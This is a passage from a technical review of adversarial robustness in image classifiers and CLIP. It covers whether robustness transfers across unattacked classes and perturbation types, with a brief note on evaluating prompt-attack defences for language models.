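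The link with difficulty is also weaker at other budgets. Dogs are the second-hardest class, but they rank fifth in protection at a budget of 0.25 and first at 1.0. Each figure comes from a single training run, so some of this reordering may be due to chance.

Changing the loss can improve transfer to classes that were not attacked. TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, adds a penalty for changes in the network's predictions under attack. A larger weight β on this penalty favors robust accuracy over clean accuracy. Losch and colleagues applied TRADES to the network trained with attacks only on cats. With β = 12, robust accuracy on the other nine classes rose from 37.8% to 42.9%, the best result they report for a single attacked class, while clean accuracy over all ten classes fell from 91% to 81%. Robust accuracy on cats rose much more, from 49.6% to 78.2%. Doubling β to 24 raised robust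 accuracy on cats slightly further but lowered it on the other classes to 41.8%.

### Splitting by example

Robustness rises much faster when a trainer puts individual images into A instead of whole classes. Attacking all 5,000 training images of cats gave 39.0% robust accuracy over the whole CIFAR-10 test set, while attacking the 5,000 images with the highest entropy, whatever their class, gave 52.1%. Attacking 15,000 images gave 63.3%, attacking half the training set gave 66.3%, and attacking all of it gave 69.0%. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-200, attacking half the training set came similarly close to attacking all of it. An attacked image takes about eight times as much computation as a clean one, so attacking only half the images cuts total computation by a little over 40%.

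We can infer little from this result about classes that were never attacked, because a random half of the images includes attacked pictures of every class. Training therefore covers every combination of class and perturbation. The test images aren't split into A and B parts either, so the scores cover the whole test set. The experiment measures how many attacked examples of each class a network needs, which is fewer than trainers usually supply. The result fits the earlier experiments with rotation and blur, where robustness became more general when training spread the altered images over many classes.

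Attacking the easiest images first works much worse than attacking the hardest first, but choosing images at random works about as well as starting with the hardest, even when A holds only 5,000 images. Two other measures of difficulty gave almost the same scores as entropy. Losch and colleagues had expected images near the boundary between two classes to contribute most, because resisting attacks on them forces the network to keep a wide margin. They conclude that closeness to the boundary has a minor effect and that the variety of the attacked images probably matters more. L-infinity attacks give similar results, except for a collapse when A contains only the hardest tenth of the images.

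Training on hard images may even reduce robustness. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2026), one experiment starts adversarial training on 5,000 hard and 5,000 random images from CIFAR-10 and drops the hard ones after 100 epochs. Dropping them improved robustness. This finding and the one from subset adversarial training can both be true, because subset adversarial training keeps the images outside A in the training set as clean images, whereas this experiment removes the hard images entirely. But together they suggest that trainers should not simply attack the hardest images they can find.

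### Later work on choosing which images to attack

Two later studies take up the question of which images deserve an attack. Ye, Wang and Bhandare (2025), in *Scaling Adversarial Training via Data Selection*, choose a quarter of each minibatch, the small group of images used for one update. They favour images with a small margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the score of its strongest rival. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, object that a margin describes the network at a single point, and that a picture with a comfortable margin may still lie close to a place where the scores change abruptly. They compare each picture x with a randomly distorted copy x̃ and attack those with the highest score

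$$s(x)=\frac{\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2}{\|x-\tilde x\|_2+\eta}$$

where f gives the network's raw class scores and η is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A high value means that a modest change to the picture moves the scores a long way.

Both studies tested on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and Asante and colleagues included the margin method in their comparison. The table gives robust accuracy in percent.

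| Images attacked in each minibatch | Ye and colleagues (25% attacked, 40-step PGD) | Asante and colleagues (20% attacked, 50-step PGD) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6 | 0.0 |
| Random choice | 30.2 | 32.0 |
| Smallest margins | 40.3 | 31.9 |
| Least stable | – | 38.5 |
| All | 38.0 | 36.1 |

A second group tried the margin method and found no advantage. There is also some reason to doubt the first study's results, because an ordinarily trained network scored 11.6% robust accuracy at a budget where it should have scored almost zero. The method saved a modest amount of time in that study, with training taking 199 minutes compared with 256 for attacking everything, but in the second study margin selection took five times as long as full adversarial training.

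Asante and colleagues' results for their own method call for similar caution. The method beat full adversarial training on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a 200-class version of ImageNet with small images, but the baseline was weak. Their fully adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network reached 36.1%, whereas Wei and colleagues reached 47.8% at the same budget. Their ordinarily trained network had only 83% clean accuracy, compared with about 95% in other studies, which suggests that all their networks trained too briefly. The method's advantage might therefore disappear with longer training. Neither study reports AutoAttack scores.

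Even if these methods work, they don't test transfer between classes. Both reselect which images to attack in every minibatch, so an image skipped in one epoch may be attacked in the next. Asante and colleagues found that the images their method selects cover all ten classes. Nobody seems to have independently replicated the experiment that bears most directly on systematic adversarial robustness, in which whole classes are left out of every attack. The code that Losch and colleagues published would make a replication fairly easy. It also includes a configuration for a much larger network, but that configuration splits the data by example rather than by class.

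### Reusing the network for a new task

Losch and colleagues tested how well robustness from attacking only part of a dataset carries over to different data. They trained networks on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet-200, attacking only part of the training data. Then, as in Shafahi and colleagues' test, they froze the features and trained a new classifier on another task. The new tasks were CIFAR-10 and house numbers (SVHN) for the CIFAR-100 networks, and everyday objects (Caltech-256) and flowers (Flowers-102) for the ImageNet-200 networks.

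The weights in the loss now make a large difference. When the trainer attacks 10 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100 and both weights are 1, only a tenth of the loss terms involve an attack, and the network reaches just 8% robust accuracy after transfer to CIFAR-10. Setting w_A to |B|/|A|, here 9, gives the two parts of the loss equal influence and raises that accuracy to 30%. The same rule works badly when the trainer attacks most of the classes. With 90 attacked classes, w_A falls to 1/9, so each attacked image counts much less than each clean one. Losch and colleagues got the best transfer by always giving attacked images more weight, with w_A falling from 18 for 10 attacked classes to about 1.1 for 90.

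With this weighting, attacking 30% of the source images transferred about as much robustness as attacking all of them, and slightly more on CIFAR-10 and Flowers-102. Attacking whole classes also worked, but required a larger share of the data. Losch reports in the thesis that a one-step attack, which takes little compute, gave similar results on the new tasks. It did worse on the original tasks, where robust accuracy was close to zero with 10,000 or fewer attacked CIFAR images.

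Attacking some of the source images can transfer as much robustness as attacking all of them, but that can still be very little. A network trained with attacks on all of CIFAR-100 reached a robust accuracy of about 20% when transferred to the house numbers. Attacking only 5,000 images matched that, and attacking 15,000 raised it to about 22%. The comparison shows that most of the attacks on the source data were unnecessary for this purpose, but it doesn't measure how robust a network would be if the trainer attacked the house numbers directly.

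The heavy weighting raises robust accuracy on the attacked classes of CIFAR-100 and on CIFAR-10, but sharply lowers it on the never-attacked classes of CIFAR-100. It is odd that CIFAR-10 gains while the never-attacked classes lose, because the network trained on attacks against neither.

One reason is that the never-attacked classes hardly count in such a loss. Their clean accuracy drops too, and an image that the network misclassifies before any attack can't add to robust accuracy. CIFAR-10, in contrast, gets its own classifier, trained only on CIFAR-10. The features may also suit the new task better because clean images, which encourage fragile features as well as robust ones, influenced them less.

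Low robust accuracy on a never-attacked class is therefore weak evidence that the network lacks robust features for it, because the features may be present but poorly used by the final layer. This weakens the case for class-by-class learning, since some apparent failures to share robustness may come from the final layer alone. One could test this by freezing the heavily weighted network and training a new final layer on clean images of all 100 classes. If the never-attacked classes then became robust, the problem would lie in the final layer. Losch and colleagues do not report such a test.

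Trainers should weight the attacked images heavily if they want robust features for later reuse, but not if they want one network that protects every class it already knows. A good score on one goal does not predict a good score on the other.

### Vision-language models

Something close to subset adversarial training takes place on a much larger scale when researchers make CLIP robust. CLIP turns pictures and captions into lists of numbers and scores a picture x for class c by their cosine similarity:

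$$s_c(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\,t_c\big)$$

The image encoder φ processes the picture, and t_c is the encoding of a caption such as "a photo of a cat". Adding a class requires only a new caption and no training images, so researchers call this zero-shot classification. CLIP's training already covered a vast range of things in clean pictures, so if only the ImageNet classes are attacked, all the other classes it learned serve as B.

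Mao and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023 with a method called TeCoA. It continues CLIP's training on attacked ImageNet pictures and rewards the image encoder for matching each one with the caption of its correct class. Schlarmann and colleagues removed the need for labels in 2024. Their method, FARE, keeps the encoding of an attacked picture close to the one that the original encoder φ₀ gave the clean picture:

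$$\min_{\phi}\ \sum_{x}\ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\big\|\phi(x+\delta)-\phi_0(x)\big\|_2^2$$

The method aims for the steady features that Nern and colleagues' theorem requires. Such features would protect a picture's score for any caption, including new ones. But the method trains only on ImageNet pictures, so the encoder may be less steady on other kinds.

*Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) gives some idea of the baseline and the trade-off. The table shows accuracy in percent on ImageNet and five of the 15 other datasets. The attack is 100-step PGD with an L-infinity budget of 1/255.

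| Dataset | CLIP, attacked | CLIP, clean | TeCoA, clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.8 | 67.4 | 52.4 |
| STL-10 (animals and vehicles) | 33.5 | 97.1 | 92.3 |
| Oxford Pets | 12.0 | 84.7 | 77.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 7.6 | 88.2 | 72.0 |
| Flowers-102 | 0.9 | 56.2 | 48.5 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.0 | 41.0 | 20.1 |
| Average of 15 (without ImageNet) | 7.9 | 62.5 | 53.6 |

The original CLIP has little resistance even to this very small attack, with an eighth of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. Mao and colleagues reported that TeCoA improved robust accuracy by more than 31 points on average over ImageNet and 15 other datasets, so a good deal of the protection extends beyond the pictures attacked in training. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (2026), which also attacks only ImageNet pictures during training, reports an average robustness gain of 6.4% over FARE.

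Gaining this robustness lowers clean accuracy, more on some datasets than on others. TeCoA lost 5 points on STL-10 and 21 on EuroSAT. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an attacker can always leave a picture unchanged. TeCoA's robust accuracy on EuroSAT's satellite images is therefore at most 20.1%. Guessing among the ten classes would give about 10%, so any robustness that carried over to these images is of little use.

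Averages over many datasets mix transfer to new pictures of attacked classes with transfer to classes that were never attacked. ImageNet's 1,000 classes include well over a hundred breeds of dog, several breeds of cat, and many cars, trucks, ships and birds. A high score on Oxford Pets or CIFAR-10 after fine-tuning on ImageNet therefore shows that robustness carries over to new pictures of things that were attacked in training, often under a different name. Tissue slides and satellite images are much better examples of never-attacked classes. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), a method that replaces the usual short captions with detailed descriptions, includes both among its 16 test sets, along with pets, cars and the CIFAR datasets. Sorting the results by whether ImageNet contains each class would give a clearer answer than any average over datasets.

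Perturbation budgets and attacks also vary. *AGFT* (2026) trains with budgets of at most 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and uses two PGD steps in training and 20 in testing. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) fine-tunes CLIP on a small version of ImageNet and tests it on 15 datasets with both ten-step PGD and AutoAttack. The AutoAttack scores are the better ones to compare with subset adversarial training, because Losch and colleagues tested that method with the same attacks.

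## Does robustness reach perturbations that were never trained on?

Training a network against one perturbation type usually gives it some robustness to others. The amount depends heavily on the types, and some training makes a network more vulnerable to attacks that the training didn't include. Researchers measure these effects by attacking every class during training and then testing with a new perturbation type. Such tests go beyond systematic adversarial robustness, which concerns only perturbations that appeared in training.

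### Five types of attack on ImageNet

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, each against a single type of attack up to a set budget. They then tested every network against five types of attack, each at six or seven budgets that doubled from one to the next, for 32 attacks in total. Three types limit the L-infinity, L2 or L1 norm of the change (the L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes to all the pixel values). The JPEG attack changes the numbers that the JPEG format uses to encode a picture, and the elastic attack warps the picture smoothly.

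The range of budgets matters because testing at a single budget can be misleading. A very mild warp fools few networks, so a network trained on L2 attacks will seem to resist warping. An extreme warp defeats every network, including those trained on warps, so no robustness will seem to transfer. Kang and colleagues therefore used the same rule to choose the range for each attack. At the smallest budget, a network trained against the attack should be about as accurate as an ordinary network on clean images. At the largest, the attack should substantially lower accuracy even after such training, or change the picture enough to confuse people. When they deliberately picked mismatched ranges from their own results to show the effect, the L1 and elastic attacks looked stronger than they were over the full ranges.

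Even with matched ranges, doubling the budget may strengthen one type of attack more than another. Kang and colleagues therefore drew only conclusions that do not depend on how the budgets of different types compare. One such conclusion is that training against elastic attacks with budgets of 4 or more generally raised accuracy against elastic attacks of that size but lowered it against all the other attacks.

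The other conclusion favours L2 training over the more common L-infinity training. Networks trained on L2 attacks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks but better against all the others. One L2-trained network matched or beat the best L-infinity-trained network on every attack in the stronger half, even when the best L-infinity-trained network was chosen separately for each attack.

These networks were given an easier test than most, because an attack succeeded only if the network chose one particular wrong class, picked at random. Usually any wrong answer counts. Kang and colleagues were also not confident that their elastic attack found the worst warps, even with 100 steps.

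### A score for unforeseen attacks

The same group built the ImageNet-UA benchmark for this kind of test. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) sets aside six attacks that should not be used in training: L1, elastic, JPEG, and three that add fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. Unlike ordinary simulated weather, the fog and snow are adversarial, meaning the attacker searches for the most damaging version.

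Some attacks are harder to resist than others, so raw accuracies are difficult to compare. The score for an attack A divides the network's accuracy by what specialised training can achieve:

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k,M)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

The score of a network M against an attack A is M's total accuracy across six attack budgets, divided by the total adversarial training accuracy (ATA) across the same budgets and multiplied by 100. ATA is the best accuracy that specialists, networks adversarially trained against A itself, reach at each budget. If M averages 30% and the specialists average 60%, M scores 50. Kang and colleagues chose the six budgets for each attack so that the specialists' accuracies fall off in roughly the same way as they do for L-infinity attacks. The mean score over the six held-out attacks is called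 mUAR.

The table gives results for ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes. Budgets refer to pixel values from 0 to 255.

| Trained against | Clean accuracy (%) | UAR, L-infinity | UAR, L2 | mUAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
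| L2, 600 | 84.7 | 61.9 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| L2, 2,400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L2, 4,800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |
| L-infinity, 8, and L2, 2,400 | 76.5 | 80.0 | 87.3 | 50.8 |

Robustness clearly extends to attacks not used in training. The best L2 training raised mUAR from 14.0 to 50.7, with substantial gains against every held-out attack except fog. That is still far below the best specialists' scores on their own attacks, which are above 80 and often above 90.

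Stronger L-infinity training eventually reduces transfer. As the training budget increases from 4 to 16, the score against L-infinity attacks rises by 17 points, but mUAR falls by about 5. Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain this fall, because raising the L2 training budget from 600 to 2,400 reduces clean accuracy by a similar amount, yet mUAR rises by more than 10 points. The networks seem to specialise in L-infinity changes, and testing only with L-infinity attacks would miss the loss of transfer.

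Adding attack types to training helped very little. Training on L-infinity and L2 attacks together took twice as much computation as training on L2 attacks alone, and raised the best mUAR from 50.7 to 50.9. Training on L-infinity and L1 attacks together gave less robustness to L1 attacks than training on L1 attacks alone.

### Nineteen attacks and newer networks

In a later revision of the paper, Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues expanded the collection to 19 attacks, none of which limits the norm of the pixel changes. They selected eight for the main score and left the rest for tuning defences. Four of the eight, the JPEG, elastic, snow and Gabor attacks, remain from the first version. Of the other four, one overlays rings like wood grain, one imitates a display glitch, one adds coloured polygons ("kaleidoscope"), and one makes the picture blocky.

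The new score, called UA2, is a plain average over this set of attacks **A**:

$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac{1}{|\mathbf A|}\sum_{A\in\mathbf A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A,f)$$

Here f is the network under test, and each attack has a single budget ε_A. Kaufmann and colleagues define three levels of distortion but report mainly the middle one, where they checked with human subjects that the images kept their meaning. The score is simpler to calculate than mUAR because it needs no specialised networks for comparison. It is also less informative about transfer, since a low score may mean either that robustness failed to carry over or that no network can resist the attack at that budget.

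The table gives accuracy in percent on ImageNet for six networks. The L-infinity test uses a budget of 4/255.

| Network and training | Clean | L-infinity | JPEG | Kaleidoscope | Snow | UA2 (all eight) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 1.6 |
| ResNet-50, L-infinity attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 0.7 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| ResNet-50, L2 attacks | 56.1 | 34.1 | 39.7 | 0.3 | 15.4 | 13.9 |
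| ConvNeXt-base, L-infinity attacks | 76.1 | 58.0 | 39.0 | 2.5 | 30.2 | 22.3 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary | 87.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 16.1 | 4.0 | 19.2 |
| DINOv2, ordinary | 86.1 | 15.3 | 14.3 | 46.2 | 14.2 | 27.7 |

Kaufmann and colleagues again recommend L2 training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage here comes entirely from the JPEG attack. The average over the other seven attacks is 10.2% for the L2-trained ResNet-50 and 10.4% for the L-infinity-trained one. On CIFAR-10, L2 training was ahead by about 4 points, but the difference disappeared with training on a much larger set of generated images. The first version has stronger evidence for L2 training because the advantage there held across several attack types and many budgets.

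Networks that never trained on attacks can also do well on the new attacks. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a modern convolutional network, has no measurable resistance to L-infinity attacks, yet its UA2 score is close to that of the adversarially trained ConvNeXt-base. ConvNeXt-V2-large does better against five of the eight attacks, including the coloured polygons, while ConvNeXt-base does much better against JPEG and snow. The two networks also differ in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training.

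DINOv2, a vision transformer trained on a large collection of images without labels, had the highest score. (Another table in the paper gives its L-infinity accuracy as 27.7%, which may be the UA2 score in the wrong column.) Ordinary improvements to a model can raise the score. Of two ConvNeXt models with about 198 million parameters each, the first-generation model scored 10.6% on UA2 and the second-generation model, which adds pretraining without labels and a new normalisation layer, scored 19.1%. Kaufmann and colleagues conclude that general progress in computer vision has partly carried over to unforeseen attacks but has done little for resistance to norm-bounded ones.

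These scores don't explain why robustness carries over to some attacks but not others. *Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (2024) makes the same criticism of the field as a whole, arguing that knowing a defence withstands one attack gives researchers little idea of which others it will withstand.

### When robustness to one type excludes another

For some pairs of perturbations, full transfer may be impossible. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove this for a simple two-class problem that other researchers had used to study the cost of robustness. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each example has one strong feature and d weak ones:

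$$x_0=\begin{cases}+y & \text{with probability } p_0\\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p_0\end{cases}\qquad x_1,\dots,x_d\sim\mathcal N(y\eta,1),\quad \eta=\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt d}$$

The strong feature x₀ usually equals the label. Each weak feature is only slightly correlated with the label, but together they predict it well. With d = 10,000 and α = 2, each weak feature has a mean of 0.02 for class +1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their sum has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so a classifier that uses only the sum is right about 98% of the time.

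An L1 attacker with a budget of 2 can lower that sum by only 2, which makes almost no difference. An L-infinity attacker with a budget of 0.04 can lower every weak feature by 0.04, which lowers the sum by 400 and leaves the classifier right only about 2% of the time. A classifier that uses only the strong feature withstands the L-infinity attacker, because a change of 0.04 can't alter the sign of a value of +1 or −1, but the L1 attacker can use its whole budget of 2 to flip that value. The contrast resembles the earlier one between a single pixel value and the average of a colour channel.

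Combining the features does not help. Tramèr and Boneh prove that no classifier can do better on average than guessing when the L-infinity budget is 2η and the L1 budget is 2. Their proof compares two attacked examples:

- An L-infinity attack on class +1 makes the weak features look like those of class −1 and leaves the strong feature alone.
- An L1 attack on class −1 flips the strong feature, so it looks like that of class +1, and leaves the weak features alone.

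These examples follow exactly the same distribution but have opposite labels, so any answer that is correct for one is wrong for the other. Let p₊₋ be the probability that the classifier answers +1 when the strong feature looks like class +1 and the weak ones look like class −1, and let p₋₊ be the same probability for the reverse case. Its accuracies under the two attacks are

$$\mathrm{Acc}_\infty=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{+-}-p_{-+}),\qquad \mathrm{Acc}_1=\tfrac12\,(1+p_{-+}-p_{+-})$$

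A classifier's accuracies under this L-infinity attack and this L1 attack always add up to 100%, whatever its design or training. If its accuracy is 90% under the L-infinity attack, it is 10% under the L1 attack.

Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity attacks combined with small rotations and translations. They arrange the features in a grid, and the spatial attacker can hide the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. With 49 possible positions (shifts of up to three pixels in each direction), a separate classifier for each attack can keep its error below 10%, but any single classifier has an average error of at least about 42.5%.

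Real photographs are less restrictive. The table gives percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbation budgets of 4/255 in L-infinity and 2,000/255 in L1. In the last column, the attacker uses whichever perturbation type works on each image.

| Trained against | L-infinity | L1 | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 71.0 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| L1 | 53.4 | 66.2 | 53.1 |
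| Both | 65.7 | 62.5 | 61.1 |

Training on L1 attacks gave three quarters of the L-infinity robustness that direct training gave, but training on L-infinity attacks gave only a quarter of the L1 robustness. Transfer can therefore depend on its direction, which a symmetrical measure of how similar two perturbation types are would not predict.

Almost no robustness transferred between L-infinity attacks and rotations. The L-infinity-trained network had about 9% accuracy under the worst rotation and translation, compared with 6% for an ordinary network and about 83% for one trained on rotations and translations. The rotation-trained network had no L-infinity robustness. Yet a network trained on both types kept 65.7% accuracy when the attacker could choose either, so an unavoidable conflict between the two cannot explain why so little robustness transfers. The results fit the view that transfer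 has to be trained for, although here the training covered both perturbations directly.

Networks trained on both types of attack still scored about 5 points lower than one trained only on L-infinity attacks. These networks classified all their attacked training images correctly, so the gap appeared only on new images. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that the networks memorised more because they could not learn features robust to both attacks.

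### Transfer that a better attack removes

Some apparent transfer disappears under a different attack. Tramèr and Boneh trained a small network on MNIST digits against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 0.3, then tested it against L2 attacks with a budget of 2. It kept 78.1% accuracy under PGD, which uses gradients, compared with 74.7% for a network trained on L2 attacks. When they added attacks that use no gradients, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, close to the 8.5% of a network without adversarial training, while the L2-trained network still had 71.8%.

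Tramèr and Boneh found the reason in the network's first layer, which had learned to respond strongly only to pixel values above about 0.3. Most pixels in an MNIST picture are black background with a value of zero, so the L-infinity attacker cannot push them past this threshold. An L2 attacker can push a few pixels past it by concentrating the change on them, but the layer's response is flat below the threshold, so the gradient gives PGD no information about which pixels to change.

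Both versions of ImageNet-UA use gradient-based attacks, so their scores may include some false transfer of this kind. That particular mechanism is less likely to affect photographs, because few are mostly pure black. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-free L1 attack was weaker than the gradient-based ones, which suggests that the measured transfer between L1 and L-infinity attacks is real. A gradient-free check would make the results for attacks such as fog or wood grain much easier to trust.

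### Mixing two perturbation types

An attacker who can use either of two perturbations might also mix them. Tramèr and Boneh define an affine attacker, who divides the effort between two sets of allowed changes S₁ and S₂:

$$S_{\text{affine}}=\{\,r_1+r_2:\ r_1\in\beta S_1,\ r_2\in(1-\beta)S_2,\ 0\le\beta\le 1\,\}$$

With β = 0.5, for example, the attacker combines an L-infinity change and an L1 change, each using half its usual budget.

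A linear classifier that withstands each norm-bounded attack separately also withstands every such mixture. It computes a score w·x + b and classifies an image by the score's sign, so a change r moves the score by w·r. Suppose that neither attack can lower the score of a given image by more than m. The first attack can lower it by at most βm using a fraction β of its budget, and the second by at most (1 − β)m using a fraction 1 − β of its own. Together they can lower it by at most m, so the mixture is no stronger than the stronger attack alone. The same argument applies to a neural network if it behaves linearly across all the allowed changes to an image.

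The guarantee depends on the attacker having to split the budget. If the attacker could use both budgets in full, the score might fall by as much as 2m. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the composite attacks of Hsiung and colleagues, in which every change has its own full range.

It also fails for some non-linear classifiers. Tramèr and Boneh return to their two-class problem with at least 200 weak features, an L-infinity budget of 3/√d and an L1 budget of 3. They construct a classifier that uses only the sign of the strong feature, which limits how much an L1 attacker gains by changing it. Its error is at most 35% when the attacker must choose one perturbation type for each example. An affine attacker can instead use a third of the L1 budget to set the strong feature to zero and two thirds of the L-infinity budget to cancel the average signal in the weak ones. Nothing in the attacked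 example then depends on the label, so no classifier can do better than guessing.

The guarantee fails for rotations and translations, even with linear classifiers, because using half the spatial budget does not necessarily halve the damage. Suppose an image has a score of 1.1, and either the full L-infinity attack or the most damaging translation lowers it by 1, so neither succeeds alone. If that translation moves the strong feature only to the neighbouring position, it uses 2 of the 49 allowed positions and leaves the attacker 47/49 of the L-infinity budget. The mixture can then succeed, because it can lower the score by about 1.96.

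Tests on trained networks broadly match the theory. Each network in the table was trained on both types but not on mixtures of them. The figures are accuracies in percent.

| Dataset and perturbations | Either type | Affine mixture |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and L1 | 61.1 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 65.7 | 56.0 |
| MNIST, L-infinity and rotation-translation | 83.8 | 62.6 |

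Tramèr and Boneh consider the small drop in the first row consistent with networks that are almost linear near the data. Mixtures with rotations and translations, which move parts of the picture, caused a much larger drop.

### From ordinary distortions to attacks

Training on random distortions can also give some protection against attacks, with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Kang and colleagues tested AugMix, which trains a network on random mixtures of simple image alterations. For a ResNet-50, it raised mUAR from 13.2 to 23.2 and clean accuracy from 94.2% to 95.1%. The score against adversarial fog rose from 15.8 to 28.6, although L2 adversarial training had not substantially improved it. AugMix helped much less against norm-bounded attacks, raising the L-infinity score only from 2.7 to 6.1, and it did not help against JPEG attacks.

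Protection in the other direction is less dependable, as Hsiung and colleagues' results for changes in colour and angle showed. But L2 adversarial training did substantially improve robustness to adversarial snow, and it gave a much higher mUAR than AugMix. Compared with random distortions, which protect weakly but rarely do harm, adversarial training offers stronger protection with a greater risk of harming something else.

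The benefit of random distortions also depends on the test. In Kaufmann and colleagues' revision, a ResNet-50 trained with AugMix and a related method scored only 1.8% on UA2, compared with 1.0% for ordinary training. The results may differ from the first version's partly because that version averages over several budgets, some of them mild, whereas UA2 uses a single medium one.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared each of their attacks with an unoptimised version that skips the search for the most damaging settings. A network's accuracy on ordinary corruptions correlated with its accuracy on the unoptimised versions. After optimisation, the pattern of results across networks looked more like that for norm-bounded attacks such as L2, even though adversarial snow, for example, resembles ordinary snow to a person.

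On CIFAR-10, combining L-infinity training with PixMix, which blends training images with patterned pictures, worked better than using either alone. The UA2 score was 41.4% with L-infinity training, 15.0% with PixMix, and 47.4% with both. Clean accuracy with both was about 3 points higher than with L-infinity training alone. Kaufmann and colleagues also found gains from methods designed for unseen attacks, such as limiting the training attack by an estimate of what people would notice.

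### Forty pretrained networks

Most of these experiments train a network from scratch, but many engineers now start from a pretrained one. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks, each fine-tuned on six small datasets with two kinds of adversarial training and three fine-tuning procedures, for a total of 1,440 configurations. Every configuration uses L-infinity attacks with a budget of 4/255 during training.

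The 23 test perturbations are 12 attacks from AutoAttack and 11 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and snow. There are four attacks for each of the L-infinity, L2 and L1 norms. The four attacks within a norm search the same set of allowed changes, so counting each norm once gives 14 types of perturbation in total. Thirteen of these are new, since training already used L-infinity perturbations with the same budget.

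The best configuration was a ConvNeXt-base network pretrained with labels on a large version of ImageNet and fully fine-tuned with TRADES. Its accuracy on clean images, the three norms and the common corruptions averaged about 66% over the six datasets (a sum of 19.79 out of a possible 30). On photographs of everyday objects and satellite pictures of land use, the best configurations exceeded 80% on all five scores. Good robustness to several types of perturbation is therefore possible after training on one. But every configuration included adversarial training, so it is unclear how much of the robustness to corruptions came from that training and how much the pretrained network already had.

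The study also asks whether a configuration that does well on one kind of test does well on the others. For the set τ of five scores, it calculates the rank correlation C between every pair and averages the absolute values:

$$\mathrm{MAC}=\frac{1}{|\tau|(|\tau|-1)}\sum_{l\neq k}|C_{l,k}|$$

With full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, this mean absolute correlation was 0.80 across all configurations. It was higher for large networks (0.85) than for small ones (0.61), and higher for designs that mix convolution with attention (0.87) than for purely convolutional ones (0.74). The study interprets high values as a sign of consistent robustness across perturbations.

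That interpretation is open to doubt because the formula ignores the sign of the correlations. A strong trade-off, in which the configurations that do best on one test do worst on another, would also produce a high value. Even positive correlations need not reflect transfer, since a network that learns a dataset badly will do badly on every test, and clean accuracy is one of the five scores. Measuring transfer would require comparing each configuration with the same network fine-tuned without attacks and with one fine-tuned on the test perturbation.

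Networks adversarially pretrained on ImageNet took the top three places when fine-tuning was short or changed only the final layer. With full fine-tuning for 50 epochs, the best of them came ninth. This fits Shafahi and colleagues' finding that robust features carry robustness to new tasks when they stay mostly fixed. With longer training, a network apparently gains more from a good general representation, since it can acquire robustness during fine-tuning.

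### Language models

Researchers can run the same kind of test on language models by training a defence on some families of manipulative prompts and testing it on others. The image experiments suggest several precautions, including searching for the most effective attack within each held-out family and comparing the defence with one trained directly on that family. Researchers also need to check how often the model still answers harmless requests, the equivalent of clean accuracy, because a model that refuses everything would appear to resist every attack. Text has no agreed equivalent of an L2 budget, so it is harder than with images to tell whether a held-out family is new or just rewords prompts from training.

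## Can the experiments tell transfer from something else?

When Losch and colleagues attacked only cats during training, the network classified 53% of attacked trucks correctly. Robustness may have carried over from cats to trucks, but a score on a held-out combination can also be high because training covered the combination indirectly or because the test attack was weak. The score can also be low even though robustness carried over. Researchers can check most of these possibilities, often on networks they have already trained.

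### When the attack gives away the class

In that experiment, every attacked training image was a cat and every clean one was something else, so a network could identify the cats in training by detecting the attack rather than recognizing the animal. Zaidi and colleagues' networks used this kind of shortcut with severe blur and rotation.

Networks readily learn from perturbations that accompany a particular class. One attack in *Better Safe Than Sorry* (2021) gave each class its own random pattern and added it to every training image of that class. This was surprisingly effective at sabotaging training in some cases. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) kept the correct labels on its CIFAR-10 training images but added to each image an adversarial perturbation made against another network. A ResNet-18 trained on these images classified only 6% of clean test images correctly, which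 is worse than guessing. When the training labels matched the perturbations instead of the pictures, its accuracy on clean test images was 79%.

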